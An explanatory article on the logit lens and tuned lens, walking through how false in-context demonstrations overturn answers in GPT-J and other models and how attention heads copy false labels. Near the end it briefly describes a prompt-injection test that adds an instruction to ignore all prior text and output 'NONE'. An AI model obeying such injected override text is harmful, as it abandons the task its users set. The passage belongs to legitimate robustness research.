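# The logit lens and the tuned lens: finding the layer where an in-context prediction goes wrong

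## How can a prediction be read from the middle of a language model?

The logit lens and the tuned lens are techniques for inspecting a language model partway through its computation. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it, and it computes each prediction through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Normally, only the state after the last layer is converted into a prediction. A lens also converts the state after an earlier layer, so a researcher can see roughly what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

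Much of the interest in these readings comes from in-context errors, which are wrong answers caused by something in the prompt, such as a worked example with a false label. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) starts from the observation that models often do well on a task with no examples but worse when the prompt contains bad ones. If so, the bad examples must take effect somewhere between the first layer and the last, and a lens is an obvious tool for finding where.

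### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Models differ in how they split text, and a single name can take several tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2), which the layers then modify. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads work in parallel and move information between positions. At each position, a head takes information only from the vectors at that token and earlier ones, and adds its result to the vector at that position. The MLP is a small neural network that works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*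 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It is simply the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream at one token position after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ for everything that layer $\ell$ adds, attention and MLP together. Then

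$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

(Through attention, $F_\ell$ also depends on the vectors at earlier positions. The notation leaves them out, but they will matter.)

Because each layer only adds to the stream, information stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues observed that the matrix that produces the output interacts mostly with a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, so layers can use the rest to pass information to later layers with little direct effect on the predicted word.

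After the last layer, layer $L$, two operations turn the vector into a prediction. The final normalisation rescales it to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each vocabulary token, then gives every token a score, its logit, which measures how well the vector lines up with that token's row. A function called softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

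Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model performs these steps at every position in the input, but the prediction at the last position is the one used to continue the text.

### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made the idea widely known. Its tests put demonstrations of a task, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt and did not change the model's weights.

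*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. The prompt pairs the input "Subpar acting" with the sentiment "Negative", then "Beautiful film" with "Positive", and ends with the input "Amazing" and a blank sentiment. To classify the last input, one compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token. This method is convenient but fragile. Using four demonstrations from a film-review dataset, Zhao and colleagues found that changing only their order could move the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3% (near chance) to 93.4%.

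The best-known candidate mechanism for carrying a label from a demonstration to the answer is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues first described in small models that had attention heads but no MLPs. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head raises the logit of B. This takes two heads in different layers. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so B's position also holds information about A. At the second A, the induction head uses that information to attend to B's position and copies B towards the output. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a single layer cannot do this because, before the first copying step, B and the second A have no information in common. The paper's model had just two layers with one head in each, and was trained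 to label a query item from preceding item-label pairs, which is a simplified few-shot prompt.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) turned the definition into a measurable test. They ran models on repeated sequences of random tokens and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raised that token's logit (copying). Random tokens make a good test because facts memorised in training can't help the model predict them.

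Matching exact words doesn't help much with film reviews, though. In the prompt above, both "Negative" and "Positive" have followed the word "Sentiment", so a head that matched only that word would have no basis for choosing between them. Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models also contain a fuzzy version of this head, which only needs an earlier item to be similar to the present one. "Amazing" is more like "Beautiful film" than like "Subpar acting", so the fuzzy head would copy "Positive". If the two labels in the prompt were swapped, the same head would copy "Negative", and the model would make an in-context error even though no part of it had malfunctioned.

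Researchers are less certain how much of in-context learning works this way. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which covers more than few-shot classification. When they switched off induction heads in small attention-only models, most of the improvement disappeared. For large models with MLPs, their evidence was mainly correlational. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a rival explanation, function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task as a whole instead of a particular token to copy. Induction heads are therefore best treated as one plausible way that a false label in the prompt leads the model to a wrong answer.

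### Deriving the logit lens

The additive structure of the residual stream makes the logit lens easy to derive. Apply the update rule repeatedly from layer $\ell$ to the end, and the model's real output becomes

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big).$$

Nothing is approximate yet. The equation splits the final state into what was present after layer $\ell$ and what the later layers added, and it holds for any $\ell$. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, obtain the logit lens from it by setting the later updates to zero:

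$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

At the last layer, nothing is left to add to the residual stream, so the reading is the model's actual output. At any earlier layer, the reading is what the model would predict if nothing more were added. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls these earlier scores pseudo-logits.

Belrose and colleagues credit the method to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous researcher who introduced it in 2020 after trying it on GPT-2. The readings from the first few layers were sometimes nonsense. The next layers gave shallow guesses, often with the right part of speech or register, and somewhere in the middle a fairly good guess appeared, which the remaining layers refined. For example, when the input stopped at the "aut" of "autoregressive", the early reading completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers gave the right ending. The distributions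 converged more or less steadily on the final one from layer to layer.

One of nostalgebraist's examples involves in-context learning. The prompt contained a phrase ending in "plasma" and then repeated the phrase up to that word. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens showed it as the top candidate only in the very last layers, even though the repetition is obvious to a reader. Barez and colleagues sketch a more gradual case, in which a twelve-layer model sees the sequence A B C A B. C might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6, climb from there and reach first place at the final layer.

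It is a bit surprising that the logit lens works, because training fits the unembedding only to the final state. As nostalgebraist pointed out, one can imagine a network that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates its vectors at every layer, and the lens would return gibberish on it. Each layer adds to a shared stream, which encourages a common format but doesn't guarantee one. The plain lens works poorly on some later models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and the tuned lens addresses this by adding a learned correction for each layer.

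### How a lens differs from a probe

Before the logit lens, researchers examined intermediate states with probes. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, trained to predict some property from a layer's vectors. To build one for sentiment, researchers would collect many reviews with known labels, record the model's state after layer 2 for each, and fit a classifier to those states. *Lenses*, a set of course notes by Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), points out that probes require a separate training run for every layer and a set of labels fixed in advance. The logit lens needs neither, because it reuses the components that the model already has for producing its output.

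The two instruments also measure different things. A sentiment probe tests whether the review's sentiment can be recovered from the state, while the lens shows which word the state ranks highest as the next token. If the prompt swaps the labels, a good probe might well recover "this review is favourable" from every layer, including the last, even as the lens output shifts towards "negative" and the model answers "negative". The lens is more relevant for locating an in-context error because the error lies in which word the model predicts.

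Barez and colleagues also warn that a probe can detect something that merely correlates with the property, and that a powerful enough probe can reach high accuracy by fitting noise. The logit lens has no parameters of its own to fit, so it can't learn the task in the model's place.

The logit lens shares the probe's main weakness, which is that it can read information from a state that later layers don't use. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers repeatedly, uses the logit lens because it requires no extra training, but treats the readings as evidence of what a state represents, not of what causes the output. To identify causes, the study alters the states and measures the effect.

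### A worked example with two labels

Suppose a model has three layers and the demonstrations in its prompt have misleading labels. The last review in the prompt is favourable, so the right answer is "positive" and the wrong answer is "negative". This example omits normalisation to keep the arithmetic simple. After layer 2, the lens gives "positive" a logit of 1.5 and "negative" a logit of 0.5. Layer 3 then adds 0.1 to the "positive" logit and 1.6 to the "negative" logit.

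| State after | Logit of "positive" | Logit of "negative" | Margin | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Layer 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Layer 3 | 1.6 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. If we look only at the two labels and ignore the rest of the vocabulary, softmax reduces to a function of the margin $m$ alone:

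$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

A margin of 1.0 gives "positive" a probability of 0.73, a margin of −0.5 gives it 0.38, and a margin of zero gives it 0.5. Belrose and colleagues use the term "prediction trajectory" for the sequence of predictions from the first layer to the last. In this example, the probability of "positive" goes from 0.45 to 0.73 to 0.38.

The crossover layer is the layer where the lens starts ranking the wrong answer above the correct one and keeps it there in every later layer. In the example, this is layer 3. Layer 1 doesn't qualify, even though "negative" was slightly ahead, because layer 2 reversed the order. Early readings are often noisy, so if the wrong answer didn't have to stay ahead, the definition would often pick out a layer where it led only by chance.

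The probability of the right answer, "positive", nearly halved at layer 3 even though its logit rose slightly, because the logit of "negative" rose much more. A layer that lowers the logit of the right answer can produce the same probability curve but would call for a different explanation, so it helps to look at the logits as well as the probability.

When we put normalisation back, it divides each layer's state by a different positive number, so margins from different layers are no longer on quite the same scale. This division alone cannot change which of two labels is ahead, but some models also add a learned constant afterwards, which can change the order when the margin is small. The crossover layer is therefore somewhat more reliable than the exact margins on either side of it.

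Researchers now take such readings routinely. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) records the logits of the answer options (A, B, C, D and so on) at every layer of a model answering multiple-choice questions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies why models miscount the letters in a word, takes one reading before a layer's attention heads and another before its MLP, so that a change can be traced to one or the other.

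In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for thirteen philosophy graduate students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt of gendered pairs (man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress) followed by "pilot", to see whether a stereotype would appear in the middle layers. "Steward" ranked high at several layers, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The participant wasn't sure what general conclusion to draw. That seems right, because this is only one prompt, and a high rank in the middle layers does not show that the model was on its way to that answer.

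Lincroft and colleagues' demonstration gives another reason to interpret lens readings with care. In a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the lens applied at the word "Tower" after layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, though neither is a likely next word. The state seems to hold facts about the tower that later positions can retrieve through attention, and the lens shows them as if they were predictions of the next token.

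The same movement of information between positions complicates the three-layer example. Layer 3 moved the margin from 1.0 to −0.5, but what it adds depends on the state it receives and on the states at earlier tokens. Layer 1 may already have tied the false label to a similar review, at the position of that demonstration, in dimensions that have little effect on the unembedding's output. Layer 3 would then only have made the label visible in the prediction, and changing either layer might have corrected the answer. The crossover is where the error first appears in the decoded prediction, which may be later than the layer where it arose.

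## At which layer do false demonstrations overturn a right answer?

The effect of false demonstrations on the decoded answer becomes clear about halfway through the 28 layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. This is the best-known result from the founding experiment on lenses and in-context errors, which Halawi and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

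The worked example above followed one prompt through three layers. Halawi and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts and found that readings taken with true demonstrations and with false ones diverge at a roughly consistent layer. How much the later layers then change the answer varies a lot from model to model.

### The prompts

The study used fourteen text classification datasets. The tasks include classifying the sentiment of a film review or a line of financial news, judging whether two medical questions are equivalent or whether one sentence follows from another, detecting hate speech, and assigning an article to one of fourteen categories. In a toy dataset called Unnatural, the task is to sort objects into "animal", "plant/vegetable" and "sport".

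Eight of the eleven models had only ordinary pretraining: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, Llama-2-7B and four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The other three were versions of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX further trained to follow instructions. For each model and dataset, Halawi and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 demonstrations each (up to 20 for GPT2-XL, which accepts only shorter inputs).

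The main comparison is between correct labels and permuted labels. With permuted labels, every demonstration is wrong, and each class gets the same wrong label throughout the prompt. In Unnatural, for instance, every vegetable might be labeled "sport", every sport "animal" and every animal "plant/vegetable". Halawi and colleagues justify this setup by arguing that people often make consistent mistakes too. For example, an inexperienced programmer may use the same wrong method name throughout a file that a model is then asked to complete.

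Two milder conditions help separate imitation of a consistent rule from the effect of bad labels in general. In the first, half of the demonstrations have correct labels and half have permuted ones, and in the second, each label is random. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, 15 points lower with random labels, and 12 points lower with half-correct labels.

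Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that copies the false labels from one that is confused and guessing. The two behave differently on tasks with three or more labels, because a confused model would spread its errors over all the wrong labels. GPT-J instead increasingly chose the label that the permutation assigned as the number of demonstrations grew, and after 40 demonstrations it did so at twice the initial rate.

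### What calibrated accuracy measures

All these accuracies are calibrated, because language models often give one label a higher probability whatever the input. On MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, GPT-J tends to give "True" a higher probability than "False" in both cases. Halawi and colleagues therefore adopted a correction from Zhao and colleagues. In a task with two labels, an answer counts as right if the correct label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset.

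Suppose a model assigns "True" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on two sentence pairs that are real paraphrases, and 0.7 and 0.6 on two that aren't. "True" is the more likely label every time, so the ordinary accuracy is 50%. But the median probability of "True" is 0.75, and both real paraphrases are above it. On the other two pairs, "False" has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, both above its median of 0.25, so the calibrated accuracy is 100%.

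With $k$ labels, the threshold rises from the median to the $\frac{k-1}{k}$ quantile. In a four-topic task, for example, the correct label's probability must be in the top quarter of that label's values. A state with no relevant information would pass this test $1/k$ of the time, the same rate as guessing. Averaging $1/k$ over the fourteen datasets gives a chance level of about 37%.

Calibrated accuracy tests whether a state separates the classes, and a state can do that without ranking the correct label first. A fall in calibrated accuracy at some layer therefore doesn't imply that many prompts have their crossover there. The correct label may already have ranked below another label, and its score may only have fallen relative to its score on other inputs. Halawi and colleagues also plotted GPT-J's uncalibrated accuracy. It was much noisier in the early layers, and on some datasets no better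 than the baseline there, but stopping early still beat the full model on a majority of datasets.

### Critical layers and overthinking

Applying the logit lens after every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth for each kind of prompt. With correct labels, accuracy tends to rise through the final layer. With permuted or random labels, it follows much the same path through the early layers, then declines.

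Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer, where the curves separate, as the first layer at which the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, it falls between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It falls at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, at layers 13 to 17 in Llama-2-7B, and at layers 10 to 13 in the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX. Judging a film review and sorting encyclopedia articles have little in common beyond the format of the prompt, so the agreement between datasets suggests that the critical layer depends more on the model than on the task.

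The halfway mark is less informative about how suddenly the gap opens. If the gap grew evenly across GPT-J's 28 layers, it would reach half its final size at layer 14, almost exactly where the measured gap does. The evidence for a sharp divergence is therefore the plotted curves, which stay close together at first. The gap also keeps growing after the halfway mark. After layer 16, GPT-J's average accuracy is 64.0% with correct labels and 47.7% with permuted ones, a gap of about 16 points, and the last twelve layers add another 12 points.

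Halawi and colleagues call the decline in the false-label curve "overthinking", meaning that the model's intermediate layers give better answers than its final layer. The word comes from research on early exit, in which a network stops partway through its computation, usually to save time. Halawi and colleagues compared the full model with an early exit on sixteen tasks: the fourteen datasets, Unnatural, and a variant of the film-review task described below. The table gives the results with permuted labels.

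| Model | Last layer kept | Tasks (of 16) where early exit beat the full model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 36 | 13 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 27 | 14 |
| Pythia-410M | 14 | 11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 13 | 12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5 | 11 |
| Pythia-12B | 16 | 11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | 16 |
| GPT2-XL, instruction-tuned | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-J, instruction-tuned | 17 | 13 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, instruction-tuned | 32 | 11 |

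Early exit helped on most tasks in every model, including the larger and instruction-tuned ones. Halawi and colleagues cite Llama-2-7B as evidence that undertraining doesn't explain the effect, since its developers trained it on ample text for its size and early exit still helped on every task.

Some of these counts are weak evidence that early exit helps. If it made no difference and each task were a coin toss, 11 or more successes out of 16 would still occur about one time in ten, and four of the models scored exactly 11. The exit layers also follow no obvious pattern. Instruction tuning moved GPT2-XL's exit layer from 36 to 7, and Pythia-6.9B's comes four layers before its critical layer. If the exit layers were chosen because each curve peaked there, the counts slightly overstate the benefit of early exit. They also don't show how large the improvements were.

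### Late attention or late MLPs?

Because the logit lens leaves out everything later layers add, the early-exit results are already a crude ablation. Halawi and colleagues refined it by ablating only the attention heads or only the MLPs in the late layers and letting the rest of the model run. The late layers are those after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. The figures are average calibrated accuracies in per cent, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

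| Model | Labels | Full model | Late layers zeroed | Only late attention zeroed | Only late MLPs zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | Permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL | Correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | Permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

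In GPT-J, removing the late layers raises accuracy under permuted labels by about 10 points. Removing only their attention heads has the same effect, while removing only their MLPs has almost none. The late drop in accuracy therefore depends on information that attention heads bring in from earlier positions in the prompt.

Halawi and colleagues had predicted this. They hypothesized that the model does not represent whether a demonstration is correct until the middle layers, at that demonstration's own position. Attention heads in late layers would then be able to retrieve this information, but heads in early layers would not because it would not yet exist. If so, the late heads depend on computation in earlier layers at other positions, as layer 3 may have done in the worked example.

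The gain is small in the other two models. GPT2-XL improves by less than 3 points without its late layers and by about 4 without its late attention. GPT-NeoX improves by less than 1 point without its late layers and gets slightly worse without its late attention, and both changes are within the margin of error. GPT-NeoX still did better with early exit on 14 of 16 tasks, even though its average barely changed. The evidence that late attention is responsible comes mostly from GPT-J, and Halawi and colleagues limit the claim to cases where overthinking is most pronounced.

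### Heads that copy false labels

Having traced the effect in GPT-J to late attention, Halawi and colleagues looked for the individual heads behind it. They expected something like the fuzzy induction heads of Olsson and colleagues, copying false labels from similar demonstrations. A false induction head, as they define it, has three properties:

- It is label-attending, meaning that it concentrates its attention on the labels of earlier demonstrations.
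- It is class-sensitive, meaning that it prefers the labels that follow inputs of the same class as the current one.
- It is label-promoting, meaning that it raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

In one of their examples, the final input is "beet". A head with the first two properties attends to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", which are all "sport" in this prompt.

A single number, the prefix-matching score, covers the first two properties. Let $\mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ be the attention that head $h$ pays to label $y_i$ when it processes the final input $x$, and let $K$ be the number of possible labels. Then

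$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{\text{same class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x,y_i).$$

In a prompt with three classes and two demonstrations of each, a head that puts 0.3 of its attention on each of the two vegetable labels and 0.05 on each of the other four scores $0.6 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) = 0.5$. A head that puts 0.1 on each of the six labels scores $0.2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4) = 0$. Dividing the second sum by $K-1$ ensures that a head scores zero when it attends equally to every label.

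This differs from the prefix matching that Olsson and colleagues tested for, despite the shared name. Their test covers literal copying, which early-layer induction heads often do, according to an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread. A head can score well on Halawi and colleagues' measure even if "beet" has not occurred before. It only has to treat beets and tomatoes as the same sort of thing, which requires a more processed representation of both.

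The scores are low in the early layers of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX and rise around the layers where each model's accuracy gap emerges. This pattern fits the hypothesis, but it is only a correlation.

To check the third property, Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of one head at a time, which is called direct logit attribution. For each head, they subtracted the change in the correct label's logit from the change in the permuted (false) label's logit. The five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in GPT-J averaged 6.5, so they strongly increase the permuted label's logit relative to the correct label's. One hundred random sets of five heads averaged −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

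The contrast is very large, but the 6.5 is better evidence of which label a head favours than of how far the head moves the model's final logits. The procedure normalises a head's output before unembedding it, which scales a weak output up to standard size. Halawi and colleagues also ran this check only on Unnatural, the dataset they had used to pick the heads.

### Removing five heads

The more demanding test was to remove those five heads, about 1% of GPT-J's total, by setting their outputs to zero, and then run the model on the fourteen real datasets, none of which had been used to choose the heads. Removing them shrank the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by 38.9% on average and lowered accuracy with correct labels by only about 1.3 points. As a control, removing five randomly selected heads barely improved accuracy under false demonstrations and sometimes widened the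 gap.

The best evidence in the study is that heads identified by their attention to vegetables and sports also affected sentiment analysis and topic classification, which would be unlikely if they had nothing to do with copying labels. On Unnatural, removing more of the high-scoring heads (15, 35 and then 75) improved accuracy further, so the first five were not the whole mechanism.

However, the reduction varied a lot between datasets. Under permuted labels, the gap shrank by 55% on SST-2, a film-review dataset, and by about a third on Financial Phrasebank and on the news dataset AGNews. Under the two milder conditions, the average reduction was 31.5% for random labels and 15.1% for half-correct ones, but the gap grew on some datasets. The table shows the percentage by which the gap shrank, so a negative number means it grew.

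| Dataset | Half-correct labels: chosen heads | Half-correct labels: random heads | Random labels: chosen heads | Random labels: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 88.7 | 23.9 | 100.6 | 21.4 |
| Poem Sentiment | 66.4 | 17.4 | 39.0 | −17.1 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 46.6 | 9.1 | 33.8 | 6.5 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 7.7 | −38.5 | 115.8 | 47.4 |
| Ethos (hate speech) | −5.2 | 7.3 | −1.2 | −2.4 |

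On the first three datasets, removing the chosen heads clearly has more effect than removing random ones. On Ethos, removing the chosen heads doesn't help. The MRPC numbers are hard to trust, since removing five random heads also closed nearly half of the gap under random labels. Such large swings in the percentages suggest that the original gap was small, so a change of a point or two in accuracy is a large share of it.

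A gap can also shrink because accuracy with correct labels has fallen. On Ethos under permuted labels, removing the chosen heads cut the gap by 29%, but accuracy with correct labels dropped by 6 points. The average loss is too small to explain the overall result, but it does make the figures for individual datasets less reliable. The control was a single random set of five heads, and Halawi and colleagues don't describe matching it to the chosen heads by layer. It shows that removing just any five heads doesn't work, but not how much removing five other late heads would have reduced the gap.

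Halawi and colleagues also note a problem with setting outputs to zero. If a head's output is normally far from zero, deleting it puts the residual stream in a state the model never encounters in ordinary use, and performance may suffer for that reason alone. They suggest replacing each head's output with its average value. In their experiment, damage from zeroing would more likely hide a benefit than create one, and they suggest it may partly explain why so much of the gap remained. The choice between zeros and averages doesn't always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five mathematics-related heads from Llama-3.1-8B cut scores on a set of word problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. That is a different model and task, so the comparison would have to be repeated on GPT-J's heads.

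Despite their name, false induction heads should copy true labels as readily as false ones. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, a 2024 paper, looked at the useful side of this behaviour.

In it, removing the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered in-context performance substantially, and far more than removing the same share of random heads. Some of its tasks used labels whose meanings were unrelated to the task, so the models had to rely on the demonstrations. GPT-J probably lost so little with correct labels because it can get most of what it needs from words like "Positive", without the copying.

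### Does the model know the right answer?

Halawi and colleagues began with the conjecture that a model given a harmful context encodes the right answer but outputs the wrong one. The lens results support a weaker version of this. After layer 16, GPT-J's accuracy under permuted labels is 47.7%, compared with 37.4% at the final layer and about 37% by chance. Some information about the right answer can therefore be decoded with the unembedding after layer 16, but it has less influence on the final prediction.

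But 47.7% is also well below the 64.0% that the same layer reaches with correct labels. More than half of the final gap already exists at that layer, so in many cases the late layers have no right answer to overturn. The averages also don't show how individual prompts changed. A net fall of 10 points could mean that 10 prompts in 100 went from right to wrong, or that 20 did while 10 went the other way.

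A more charitable explanation is that the model has simply learned from the prompt that the labels have new meanings. Forty consistent demonstrations are decent evidence that they do. Halawi and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" in SST-2 with "A" and "B". They reasoned that if the model were only learning a new code, the lens readings should look the same with either pair of labels. Instead, accuracy fell in the later layers with both pairs, but was above chance in the earlier layers only with the real sentiment words.

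This control shows that the meaning of the label words matters. It also shows that overthinking alone is not evidence that a model knew the right answer. Only the prompt determines which label means a favourable review, so a model shown "B" for every favourable review is not wrong to answer "B". Its measured accuracy still starts at chance and falls below it as the model learns the code, which counts as overthinking even though the model had no right answer to begin with. Only an early accuracy above chance points to knowledge of the right answer.

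Halawi and colleagues tried fifteen prompt formats for SST-2. With false demonstrations, accuracy rose and then declined across the layers in ten of them, all of which used "Positive" and "Negative" or "good" and "bad" as labels. The four formats without this effect used "Yes" and "No", "True" and "False", or the numbers 0 and 5. The remaining format did poorly even with correct demonstrations. One plausible explanation is that the middle layers link a favourable review to favourable words, and later layers apply the labelling rule that the demonstrations imply. If the label is "Yes" or "5", the lens would detect much less from the first step. This can't be the whole explanation, because several other datasets also use "True" and "False" or "yes" and "no", and early exit helped GPT-J on nearly all of them.

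The effect of random labels is harder to explain as the model learning a new code, since the labels follow no consistent rule. They still lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 15 points, and early exit still helped. Early exit also helped in Halawi and colleagues' preliminary test of prompt injection, where hostile text is put in the input to override the task. They added an instruction to ignore everything before it and output "NONE", and GPT-NeoX did better on eight tasks when they stopped it at layer 20. Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens to find overthinking in more models. In their abstract, Halawi and colleagues call false induction heads a "possible mechanistic cause" of overthinking, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

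Some overthinking occurs even when every demonstration is correct. Halawi and colleagues report that exiting at the critical layer improved accuracy on a majority of datasets across all models. They also describe a net benefit from removing GPT2-XL's late layers or late attention, but their averages are slightly lower after removal (53.7% and 54.1%, against 54.2% for the full model). They suggest that what a model learns in pretraining may not quite match what a few-shot task requires. If so, part of the gain from stopping early is unrelated to false labels. In GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers adds 0.9 points with permuted labels and 0.5 with correct ones, so the effect specific to false demonstrations is very small. In GPT-J, the same step adds 10.3 points with permuted labels and subtracts 1.5 with correct ones.

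## When does the logit lens misread a layer?

The logit lens works much better on some models than on others. It usually produces sensible predictions from GPT-2's middle layers, but in GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got nothing interpretable before layer 21.

A researcher can at least notice an obvious failure like this. Errors are harder to notice when the readings look sensible but are off by a similar amount on every prompt. The researcher can then mistake the constant error for something the layer has computed, or even for a right answer that later layers override.

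### The missing average update

Setting the later updates to zero removes two things at once. Split the sum of those updates into its average over many texts, $\mu_\ell$, and the deviation from that average on the present prompt, $\delta_\ell$:

$$\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1}) = \mu_\ell + \delta_\ell.$$

The logit lens is meant to leave out $\delta_\ell$, which holds what the later layers compute about this prompt, but leaving out $\mu_\ell$ is a mistake. $\mu_\ell$ is the average of what the later layers add across inputs, and the model may come to depend on it as a fixed correction. Belrose and colleagues point out that replacing it with zero is somewhat arbitrary. If the average is far from zero, the unembedding receives a state unlike any it normally gets.

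Suppose the two candidate answers are "dog" and "cat", and let $w_{\text{dog}}$ and $w_{\text{cat}}$ be their rows in the unembedding. Ignoring normalisation, the omitted average changes the lead of "dog" over "cat" by $(w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{cat}})\cdot\mu_\ell$. If this change is −0.8, the later layers move the prediction 0.8 logits towards "cat" on average. The lens leaves out this shift, so it overstates the lead of "dog" by 0.8 logits on every prompt.

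*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the logit lens with the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction. In the first third of the model, their predictions differed greatly, but removing the tuned lens's learned constant eliminated almost all of the difference. That constant need not equal the missing average update. It is trained to match the final output, and where a state contains little to decode, a constant that reproduces general word frequencies will do that fairly well. Neither lens seemed to give meaningful readings in those layers.

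### Drift between layers

The lens can also misread a layer where directions in the residual stream have different meanings than they do at the last layer. Suppose that a state has two dimensions, and that the unembedding's row is (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "cat". At the last layer, the state is (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a cat, so the lens reads both correctly. Suppose that an earlier layer holds the same states rotated by 90 degrees, as (0, 1) for a dog and (−1, 0) for a cat. The rotation loses no information, and a later layer can reverse it, but the lens ranks "cat" first by one logit in both cases. Adding a constant couldn't fix this, because the margin between the words is the same in both readings.

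Belrose and colleagues call such changes representational drift. They measured drift with covariance matrices, which record how each pair of dimensions varies together across inputs. For the matrices $A$ and $B$ of two layers, the similarity is

$$\frac{\langle A,B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F},$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the denominator removes differences in overall scale. A value of 1 means that the two layers have the same pattern of variation. In Pythia 12B, similarity falls smoothly as the layers get further apart, once two extreme dimensions are excluded. The covariance also often changes sharply at the final layer, which is unfortunate because that is the layer the unembedding is fitted to.

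Covariance is only indirect evidence of a misreading. It can change because a layer has added new information, and two layers with identical covariance might still use the same direction for different things. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) demonstrates a misreading more directly, in a transformer with units designed to be easy to interpret. Applying the raw unembedding to what those units write in the middle layers gives mostly uninterpretable results, while a tuned lens reveals the computation behind a completion several layers earlier. The architecture is unusual, so the result is better evidence of the effects drift can have than of how common drift is.

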